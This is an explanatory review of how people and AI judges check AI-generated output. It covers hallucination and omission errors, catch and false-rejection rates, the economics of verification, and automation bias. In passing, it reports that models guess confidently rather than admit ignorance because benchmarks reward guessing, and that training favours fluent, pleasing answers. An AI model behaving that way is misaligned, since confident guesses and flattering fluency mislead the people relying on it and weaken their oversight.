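# Checking AI-Generated Output: Its Value, How People Learn It, and How Far AI Can Do It

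## What it means to check an AI system's output

AI systems now write text, computer code and analysis in seconds and at very low cost, but some of what they write is wrong, so it needs checking. Checking, or verification, means deciding whether an output meets a stated standard, using evidence beyond how plausible the output looks. The standard may be accuracy (the figures in a summary match the accounts) or fitness for purpose (the letter answers the complaint the customer made). The checker may be a person, a second AI system or a mechanical test. Researchers in psychology, medicine, education and computer science have measured how well such checkers do, but their results are easy to misread without a few definitions.

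Checking whether a text is right is different from checking whether a machine wrote it, though people often confuse the two. Experiments on authorship measure the latter. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a participant scores a hit by judging an AI to be an AI. Someone could get every one of those judgments right without knowing whether any statement in the exchange was true. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who design job tests that let candidates use an AI assistant, deliberately separate the two questions in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They mark the delivered work regardless of who drafted it, so identical documents get identical marks. The recipient sees only the document and wants to know whether it is right, the sender is responsible for it either way, and nobody can reliably establish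 authorship.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The score helps estimate how many errors to expect, but it doesn't identify them. A model that scores 95% will get about fifty of a thousand similar questions wrong, and verification means finding those fifty. The person checking usually lacks the ground truth that the benchmark's makers had, meaning the independently established right answers.

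Reading for plausibility is harder to tell from verification because it looks the same from the outside: someone reads the text attentively, finds nothing odd and approves it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) argues that AI generates plausible work, so inspecting the surface cannot show whether the work is reliable. On Ma's account, verifying a scientific paper requires a reader to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and check that the evidence supports the claims. Similarly, checking a citation means opening the source, even if the citation looks perfect on the page.

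### Why fluent wording proves little

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text which sequences of words are likely, and it writes by producing likely sequences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically why this produces falsehoods. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. But a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones unless it has learned that particular date from the text. The paper derives a rough minimum for the resulting error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only this first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text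 is true.

A model writes a well-formed sentence around the date whether the date is right or wrong. Models learn grammar, tone and layout best and facts like the date worst, so a polished sentence is little evidence that its facts are right.

Developers then train the model further, often to reduce such falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues think that models still guess after this second stage because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits ignorance. The paper's examples illustrate this argument about incentives but don't prove it. In May 2025 the researchers asked one openly available model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

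### Four kinds of error

The best-known kind of error is the invented fact or source. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six references to nonexistent cases. An invention can also be a single word. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that changed the description of a patient's heart valve narrowing from "moderate" to "severe".

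A model can have correct information and still reason its way to a wrong answer. In ten trials, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, and the word was in the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) distinguishes such failures from ignorance, because the model has the relevant information but does not use it where it is needed.

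Checking an answer also means checking whether it fits the request. Researchers at Dartmouth studied 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and compared AI-drafted replies with what physicians would write. The drafts often ran too long and skipped follow-up questions, according to Shryock in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. If a patient writes that a headache has come back, and the sensible reply is to ask when it started, a page of general advice about headaches is the wrong reply even if all of it is accurate.

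An omission is something the output should contain but doesn't, such as a drug allergy that the patient mentioned but the consultation note leaves out. Omissions seem to be the most common error in AI-written medical records. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three published audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. A table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues that found 25 omissions and 2 inventions per 100 clinical summaries. These counts depend on how complete a record ought to be, since the writer of a good short note leaves some things out deliberately.

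Omissions are also the hardest errors to see. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using lists of acceptable answers. To find a missing entry, a reviewer has to work out independently what belongs on the list, which means doing the original task again, whereas a wrong entry is there on the page to be questioned. When Chen and colleagues planted both kinds of error in lists and had language models review them, the models caught the wrong additions six to seven times as often as the omissions.

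Fox and colleagues found the same gap in medical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and had AI judges (language models that grade other output) score each note against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. It helped to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note, but the better of two methods that did this still flagged only 37% of the notes with something missing.

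It is less clear whether people have the same weakness. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) describes a "feature-positive effect", long known to psychologists, in which people detect a cue that is present more readily than one that is absent. Yet in a study of AI-drafted patient messages that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Perhaps doctors know what a reply should contain and so don't need the list that the machine judges lacked. But the physicians' task was different from the machine judges', so the comparison is only suggestive.

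### Accepting and rejecting

Whatever kind of error the checker is looking for, a check ends with the checker accepting or rejecting the output. Since the output is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection (under-reliance) |
| **Output is wrong** | Missed error (over-reliance) | Caught error |

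Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects. The false-rejection rate, *r*, is the share of right outputs that the checker rejects. The error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, so it measures the producer rather than the checker.

Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI output, and under-reliance is rejecting right AI output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments that measure one or both. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that the terms describe what people do, not how they feel. A person may distrust a system and still accept its wrong answer for lack of time, or out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence oneself. Some experiments record the person's own answer first and use a narrower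 definition. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, counts over-reliance only when someone switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. This excludes cases where a person and an AI make the same mistake independently, since their agreement is not evidence that the AI influenced the person.

Discernment is the ability to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. It requires both a high *c* and a low *r*. A checker who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but no discernment, because they also reject every right output. Peh and colleagues argue that an exam that scores only the errors caught therefore rewards suspicion. They recommend that examiners include true but surprising statements among the false ones and penalise candidates who "correct" them.

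Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, measures separately how well someone tells two things apart and how readily they say "reject". The first measure, written *d′*, is *z*(*c*) − *z*(*r*), where *c* is the percentage of flawed work rejected, *r* is the percentage of sound work rejected, and *z* converts a percentage into a distance along the standard bell curve. The second can change while the first stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns language models that audit recommendations, uses this distinction to form a hypothesis that showing the auditor a longer record of how a recommendation came about might make it reject more sound work without making it worse at telling sound from flawed.

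### Why overall accuracy misleads

Take 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a checker with a catch rate of 60% and a false-rejection rate of 10%.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| **Wrong answers** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The checker catches 30 errors and misses 20. This more than halves the error rate, from 5% of all answers to 2.3% of the 875 accepted ones. But the checker also rejects 95 correct answers, so 76% of its rejections are mistaken. Its verdicts are correct for 885 of the 1,000 answers, an accuracy of 88.5%, which is lower than the 95% it would have scored by accepting every answer.

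The cause is the base rate. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a small rate of mistakes on the right answers outweighs a good rate of success on the wrong ones. Checking gives higher overall accuracy than accepting everything only if *c* × *e* is larger than *r* × (1 − *e*), and with these numbers the false-rejection rate would have to fall below about 3.2%. With a worse producer that gets 200 answers in the thousand wrong, the same checker, no more skilled than before, scores 84% against 80% for accepting everything.

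Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what a checker contributes. It mixes the checker's skill with the producer's error rate, and it gives equal weight to missed errors and false rejections, which are seldom equally bad. Ignoring the effort of checking, the checker in the first example is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about three times the harm of a false rejection (95 divided by 30). This condition is easy to meet when a rejection only means that someone takes a second look.

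Overall accuracy can fall even when a smaller share of the accepted answers is wrong. Suppose the checker becomes more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so that *d′* stays the same, and its false-rejection rate rises to 30%. Under the formula, its catch rate is then about 84%. Overall accuracy drops to 71%, while the share of errors among accepted answers falls to about 1.2%.

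*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can lead to choosing the wrong checker. It compares two judges on 1,000 items, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable items, while Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but Collot and colleagues prefer A because it scores higher on Youden's *J*, which is *c* − *r*. *J* does not depend on the error rate, and it gives a checker that accepts everything a score of zero. It is well suited to comparing how often different models misbehave, which was the paper's purpose. It is not enough on its own for deciding which individual answers to release, because it weighs the two rates equally whatever the stakes.

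*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is a close real-world counterpart to this arithmetic. In it, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The participants' final accuracy was between 62% and 67%, depending on how much of the AI's working they saw. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected a correct answer. Their catch rate was about 39% and their false-rejection rate about 28%, so they showed little discernment. Participants who saw the most detail were five percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's verdict, mostly because they agreed more often with the AI, which was usually right. Their catch rate was no better and may have been lower (35% against 44%), though the experiment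 was too small to confirm a drop.

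## Whether checking becomes more valuable when output becomes cheap

The calculations so far have ignored what checking costs. A check takes somebody's time, and AI has made output far cheaper without making that time cheaper to the same degree. Some economists conclude that checking is becoming the scarce part of knowledge work, and therefore the valuable part. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, develop this argument at length. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that works with wide autonomy across many kinds of task.)

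### The argument

Catalini and colleagues build a mathematical model around two costs. The cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls for every task at once as computers improve and data pile up. The cost of verifying the result is:

wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether something worked. It can be milliseconds for code that won't compile and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can often predict how something will turn out. Faster computers don't directly change any of the three quantities.

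More experienced checkers can also cost more overall, because their higher wages can outweigh the time they save. In this formula, a checker with twice the experience needs half the time, but if their wage is three times as high, the check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease".

Every task falls into one of four zones, depending on whether AI can do it for less than a person's wage and whether a person can check the result within the budget the task justifies.

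| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap for AI to do** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard for AI to do** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

AI adds to useful output only in the Safe Industrial Zone. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably check, and they expect it to widen. Tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone count in both shares and cancel out, so the gap equals the Runaway Risk Zone minus the Human Artisan Zone. This makes it a rough measure. If AI can cheaply do 50% of tasks, people can affordably check 50%, and 30% are in both groups, the gap is zero, even though 20% of tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where AI can do them cheaply but people can't affordably check them.

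Without the notation, the argument has three premises:

1. The cost of producing work falls faster than the cost of checking it.
2. Errors that nobody catches cause losses.
3. Checking cannot be automated as fast as production.

The conclusion is that checking becomes the scarce input and its value rises.

The equations are assumptions about how costs behave, not measurements of them, so the premises need evidence from elsewhere.

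### What a check costs

How long a check takes depends heavily on the task. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, though solving it may have taken an hour. A model writes a citation in a second, but opening the source and reading the relevant part takes minutes. Running tests on a computer program is quick, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of, and reading the code to find other faults can take as long as writing it. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy works, and even then nobody sees how the rejected alternative would have done.

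Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives more examples of this kind, such as a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test for any benefit. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works best when people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score follows quality closely and ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them.

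As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular, so this record is weak evidence of how well AI does on hard-to-verify work. If the law holds, AI will become most accurate where checking is quickest, and most of the remaining errors will be in work that is slow to check. People would then spend more of their checking time on slow cases, even if no particular kind of check became slower.

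Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key lets anybody mark a hard mathematics problem, and a good set of tests does much the same for code. Suppose a set of tests takes ten hours to write and cuts each check from 20 minutes to 2. By the 34th program, the tests have saved more time than they took to write. When there is a lot of similar output, it therefore makes more sense to build automatic checks than to hire more people to check by hand.

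Prose is harder to prepare for checking. Ma points out that a scientific paper's author works out the structure of the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct that structure from the text. Ma proposes that authors publish a chart of claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the paper. Ma also argues that the labour of writing a plausible paper used to keep much careless work from reaching reviewers, and that AI has weakened this filter. Reviewers won't necessarily do worse as a result. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and start-up investing, finds in a theoretical model that giving applicants AI can either raise or lower the number of mistakes evaluators make, depending on whether it changes the experts' applications or the non-experts' more.

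Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, prompted seven models to write misleading news articles on 60 topics and had an AI agent with web search fact-check them. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about twelve times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive writing model to 169 for the cheapest.

Nearly all of that spread comes from the price of writing, which varied from 0.13 to 4.34 cents, while the price of checking stayed between 15 and 22 cents. So when a cheaper model comes out, the ratio goes up even though checking costs no more than before. Checking is also cheap in absolute terms: 18 cents pays for about eleven seconds of work by a person earning $60 an hour. But the agent could use only public web pages and could not settle claims that need an expert or private data. The articles were also designed to mislead, so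 they may be harder to check than ordinary AI text.

These prices don't show change over time, but some evidence of it comes from software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the company Faros collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Faros is a vendor and its data are observational, so other changes in the teams may explain part of the pattern. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if writing code had become easier but reviewing it had not.

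### When it pays to delegate

Whether AI is worth using for a task depends on the whole cost of using it, of which generating the output may be a small part. Let *G* be the time it takes to generate the output, *V* the time to check it, *F* the time to fix an error that the check catches, *L* the loss from an error that it misses, and *H* the time it would take to do the task oneself. With the error rate *e* and catch rate *c* defined earlier, delegating pays when

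*G* + *V* + *e*·*c*·*F* + *e*·(1 − *c*)·*L* < *H*

In this example, a task would take a person an hour. AI generates a version in 5 minutes, and checking it takes 20. One output in ten is wrong, and fixing a caught error takes 30 minutes. The table gives the average total in minutes, including losses converted into minutes.

| Loss from a missed error | Catch rate | Delegate and check | Delegate without checking | Do it oneself |
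|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70% | 36.1 | 35 | 60 |
| 1,500 | 70% | 72.1 | 155 | 60 |
| 1,500 | 90% | 42.7 | 155 | 60 |

When the stakes are low, delegating saves time, but checking is not quite worth the effort. When the stakes are high and the checker is mediocre, the person should do the task themselves. A better checker makes the same task worth delegating, which is the strongest argument that skill at checking is valuable. If generation took no time at all, that would save only 5 minutes in any of these cases.

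The rule leaves out false rejections. If the checker also rejects 10% of the correct outputs and each rejection leads to half an hour of needless rework, delegating with a check takes another 2.7 minutes on average. The rule also assumes that the person's own work contains no errors, or that *H* already accounts for them.

The net value of checking a single item is the difference between the two ways of delegating: *e*·*c*·(*L* − *F*) − *V*. This value falls as AI gets more accurate, unless people also start to use AI for work where mistakes cause larger losses. With the higher loss and a catch rate of 70%, a check has a net value of 83 minutes when 10% of outputs are wrong, but that value turns negative once the error rate drops below about 2%.

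Greater volume does not necessarily keep checking worthwhile when the error rate falls. Suppose the error rate drops from 10% to 1% while output grows from 100 items a week to 1,000. There are still ten wrong items, and catching seven of them still saves 10,290 minutes. But checking everything now takes 20,000 minutes instead of 2,000, which is more time than it saves. Volume raises the value of checking only if each check takes less time or the checkers can pick out the items most likely to be wrong or most harmful if they are.

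Experiments that time people at work with and without AI make roughly the same comparison, but leave out the losses that come later. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known one, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had contributed to for five years on average, and AI was allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (the 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, was 2% to 39% longer).

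That result is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. The 10 programmers who returned took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new participants took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no change, and METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are likely to be the tasks where it helps most. Others declined to take part. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

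Separately, METR (2026) used records of seven of its own technical staff's sessions with a coding agent in January 2026 to estimate that the work would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. METR described this as a soft upper bound on the true benefit. One reason is that people take on different tasks when AI makes them easy. Someone who builds an interactive chart in ten minutes has not saved a day if they would never have spent a day on it, so *H* overstates what they gained. For that reason, METR (2026) later asked 349 technical workers how much more value AI helped them create, instead of how much time it saved.

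### Why firms release unchecked work

Uncaught errors can be expensive. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of what the government had paid for a 237-page report that contained references to nonexistent papers and a misattributed legal quotation. Fahn and Li, two economists at the University of Hong Kong, note that the case led to extra work and lost trust even if the report's broad conclusions were defensible.

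But a firm that causes a loss does not always bear it. Suppose that in the earlier task, where a missed error loses 1,500 minutes, the firm bears 300 of them and its customers bear the rest. Counting only the firm's own time and losses, releasing the work unchecked takes 35 minutes and checking it takes 36.1, so the firm skips the check. Counting everyone's, the total is 155 minutes without the check and 72.1 with it. This is a central part of Catalini and colleagues' model, in which firms take the savings from automation and leave part of the risk to others. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* describes something similar in software, where AI writes more code than reviewers can read and companies often ship it anyway.

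Even where the firm would bear the whole loss, its employees may not check. Fahn and Li point out that managers mostly reward visible work, such as reports and slides, which AI lets people produce with little effort. A careful check is slow and produces little that a manager can see, especially if it finds no errors. Fahn and Li suggest promoting people who catch subtle errors and having teams agree on specifications and tests before the AI writes the code.

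Paying reviewers for accuracy gets more expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". Suppose an employer pays reviewers a bonus for each final answer that is right, and a careful check catches 70% of errors but takes effort that the reviewer values at $5. If 10% of the AI's answers are wrong, checking raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by seven percentage points, so the check is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least about $71. If only 1% are wrong, the bonus has to be about $714, and a reviewer who approves everything would still collect it 99% of the time.

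The paradox depends on how the employer pays. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes it under certain payment schemes and looks for others that would keep reviewers working at an affordable cost. Under the simple bonus, though, checking can be very valuable to the public while the people who could do it have little reason to.

### Whether AI can do the checking

If AI made checking as quick and easy as it has made writing, people's time would no longer limit how much gets checked. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, thinks this may happen. He suggests that language models (LLMs) may be better at refereeing than at writing, and he predicts that documents will come with a checklist on which several models have confirmed that the facts are accurate, the reasoning is consistent and the main idea is new. He also argues that readers who could test quality directly would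 have less need of an author's reputation, whereas many people expect AI to make reputation more important because polished writing no longer distinguishes good work from bad.

He also sketches a model in which someone has ideas of unknown value and can pay to find out what each is worth before choosing one. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each check costs 0.08, having ten ideas instead of one raises the expected payoff, net of checking costs, from 0.42 to 0.60, and further ideas add almost nothing. If each check costs 0.005, ten ideas raise it from 0.50 to 0.87. Plentiful ideas and cheap checks therefore make each other more valuable. Expensive checks also limit what any number of ideas can be worth, which is the bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues describe. The person in this example would benefit from cheaper checks, so the bottleneck gives people a strong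 reason to automate checking.

Ma doubts that better AI would be enough. One reason is that paper mills and careless authors will keep using whatever produces plausible text at the lowest price, however good the best systems become. Another is that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, whereas someone has to apply a better verifier to each paper separately. This second reason is less convincing on its own, because the generator also has to run once per paper. The important factors are the cost of each run and whether the verifier gets the answer right. Huang and colleagues' prices suggest that an AI check costs more than an AI draft but is still very cheap.

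Accuracy is the more serious problem. Catalini and colleagues accept that the price of having AI check AI will fall towards zero, but they expect the checker to share many of the producer's blind spots. Their model assumes the size of the resulting loss in accuracy. Fahn and Li distinguish types of work by whether they can be checked mechanically. The program Lean can confirm a mathematical proof this way, but no such program exists for a consultant's recommendation. Fahn and Li also cite evidence that people look less carefully once an algorithm has made a first check, so adding an AI checker may reduce human checking.

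The accuracy a checker needs can also rise as the work goes on. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep those that pass a check and train on them. Such a system might produce 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are right and new, 500 are wrong, and the rest repeat known results. A checker that accepts 90% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones lets through 90 new discoveries and 25 errors. Later, when the easy discoveries have run out, perhaps only 5 of the 1,000 are right and new, while 500 are still wrong. The same checker now lets through four or five new discoveries and 25 errors. To keep errors from outnumbering discoveries, it would have to accept fewer than 1% of the wrong candidates. This problem arises only if the share of wrong candidates doesn't shrink along with the share of new discoveries.

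The claim that checking resists automation also depends on how checking is defined. In Catalini and colleagues' model, once a kind of checking becomes measurable, as when a set of tests can do it, it counts as production rather than human verification. Human verification is then hard to automate by definition, since it consists of whatever nobody has automated yet. The claim is informative only with an estimate of how much work is left in that category, and the amount may shrink even while what remains stays scarce.

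### Who gets the value

The value of a check can differ widely between society, the checker's employer and the checker. In the example where the firm bears a fifth of the losses, checking one item is worth 83 minutes to society but has a slightly negative value for the firm. The checker's wage depends on how many other people could do the job. If any careful reader can spot the errors, the wage will stay low even if each error caught saves a lot of money.

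According to Murray, Catalini expects the profits to go to companies that understand the risks of AI output well enough to take responsibility for it, which Catalini calls "liability as a service". An insurer or a consultancy could earn such profits without raising its reviewers' pay. Experts may also reduce their own value, because their corrections to an AI's work can become training data for the next version. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Their formula implies that if experts' wages do rise, more work becomes too expensive to check.

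Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, give a reason why pay for careful work might fall. Invented numbers can illustrate their model. Suppose a worker needs 10 in pay to make up for the effort of careful work, which always succeeds, and 6 for minimal work, which succeeds 80% of the time. Success is worth 100 to the firm, which cannot see effort and so pays only for success. The firm must pay at least 20 to make careful work worthwhile for the worker, because the extra effort requires 4 in compensation and raises the chance of being paid by 20 percentage points.

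Now AI reduces the effort of careful work to 9 and of minimal work to 3. The difference between them has grown from 4 to 6, so careful work now requires pay of 30. The firm earns more by accepting minimal work, for which average pay of 3 is enough if the worker has no better offer. The worker's gain after subtracting effort falls from 10 to 0, and the firm's profit falls from 80 to 77.

Fahn and colleagues list verification among the duties that such a firm stops paying for. A reviewer who does the minimum approves everything, and this succeeds more often as the AI becomes more accurate. Fahn and colleagues' result assumes that AI makes adequate work easier by more than it makes careful work easier. They support this assumption with studies of writing and customer service in which weaker workers gained most. A tool that made careful checking much easier, for instance by finding the relevant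 passage in each source, would have the opposite effect.

Evidence from the labour market is so far indirect. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was mostly in occupations where AI replaces people's work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mainly supports their judgement. This fits the idea that demand is moving towards judgement, but the finding concerns employment rather than pay, and it does not separate checking from other kinds of judgement. Testing whether checking earns a premium would require comparing the pay of people who mainly review AI output with that of similar people who do the work themselves.

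### Where future checkers come from

The decline in junior jobs may also leave fewer people able to check AI output later. People usually learn to judge work by doing it, and juniors have traditionally done the routine parts while supervised by someone more experienced. If AI takes over those parts, firms save money now but train fewer experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

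In their model, expertise grows with study and practice multiplied together, and it fades unless it is renewed. If study and practice count equally, halving practice slows the growth of expertise by about 29%. Without practice, expertise doesn't grow, however much people study. In robotic surgery, for example, automation left trainee surgeons with so little to do that some picked up essential skills through unofficial "shadow learning", according to a 2019 study by Beane that Catalini and colleagues cite.

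Market incentives may not correct this. A firm that trains juniors pays the whole cost, but other firms can hire them once they are good, so each firm would rather others did the training. The shortage would also take years to appear, because today's senior staff trained before the change. Fahn and colleagues list several other recent economic models of the problem, including one by Ide in which less unwritten knowledge is passed on when early-career tasks are automated.

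All of this rests more on theory than on measurement. The employment figures show a decline in young people in the exposed jobs, which may have causes besides AI. They do not show that people who start work today will be worse at judging it in ten years. It is unclear how much routine production someone needs to do to become a good checker. Catalini and colleagues think that AI could supply realistic practice cases at low cost and let people build expertise faster than a traditional apprenticeship does. In their model, simulated practice can replace real practice to the extent that the two are alike, but somebody has to pay for the trainee's hours, since work on simulated cases produces nothing that a firm can sell.

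## Why people overlook AI errors, and what prompts them to look

People with plenty of practice still approve wrong output, even when they know enough to reject it. Psychologists have several explanations for this. Researchers have tested some on AI output, but others come from older studies of aviation, airport X-rays and medical scans, and may apply less to people reading AI text.

### Deferring to a machine

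The best-documented explanation is automation bias. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found it in a very easy task. Volunteers played clinicians who had to decide whether tissue samples showed a disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more numerous. Some got advice on each sample from a simulated AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. They made more errors than volunteers who worked alone, even after a warning that the AI could be wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people kept making the AI's mistakes after they had stopped using it. Expertise does not fully protect against this bias. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, physicians scored lower with flawed suggestions from ChatGPT than with sound ones.

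These experiments leave open whether people defer to machines in particular, since wrong advice from a colleague might have misled them just as much. *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. In one version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair mark.

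When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points, or 14% more, if it was labelled as AI's. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. The estimated difference in that model is 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include an effect of the same size.

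The experiment measures how willing teachers are to overrule a mark, not how well they spot errors, because the list already showed which answers were correct. Every suggested mark was also wrong, so the experiment can't measure how often teachers reject correct marks or how well they tell correct marks from wrong ones. More than four fifths of the gap was also there when teachers thought a colleague had suggested the mark, so most of it had nothing to do with AI.

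Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. After the marking, they asked the teachers to rate the grader's ability, and in their analysis these ratings account for about 73% of the label's effect. But teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The teachers might also have chosen ratings that justified the mark they had just given.

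According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, teachers who were younger, more highly educated and more confident with technology were the most likely to defer to a harsh AI mark. The paper itself is more cautious, because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. Enthusiasm for AI marking does not explain why teachers deferred, since their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5.

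### Fluent writing and answers already seen

Fluent, confident writing may also make people less likely to check. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that people judge a message partly by how fluent and confident it is, and that this works reasonably well with human speakers, who lose their reputation if they are often confident and wrong. A language model has no reputation to lose in the conversation. Its training also favours answers that readers like, and these tend to be fluent and confident.

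The idea that fluent writing leads people to overlook AI errors is mostly an inference from older psychology, which found that people are more inclined to believe statements that are easy to read. The closest test with AI output is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. When the chatbot explained its answers, people accepted more of them, both right and wrong. Similarly, people in the used-car experiment described earlier agreed with the AI more often when they saw more of its working. But an explanation adds arguments as well as fluent text, so neither experiment proves that fluency was the cause.

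Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites an experiment that provides direct evidence of anchoring on AI advice. People made better decisions if they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. Anchoring might also explain why the Greek teachers corrected only part of a colleague's error, but confirming that would have required a group of teachers who marked the same exercise without seeing a suggested mark.

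### When to stop, and who is responsible

It is usually harder to tell when you have finished checking a report than when you have finished writing one, because you don't know whether it contains an error, where the error would be or what it would look like. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, makes this point in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association. She calls the effort of checking AI output the "verification burden". Part of the burden is time, because finding an error leads to a correction and then another check. Feigh also cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake in an AI suggestion if the fix took more work.

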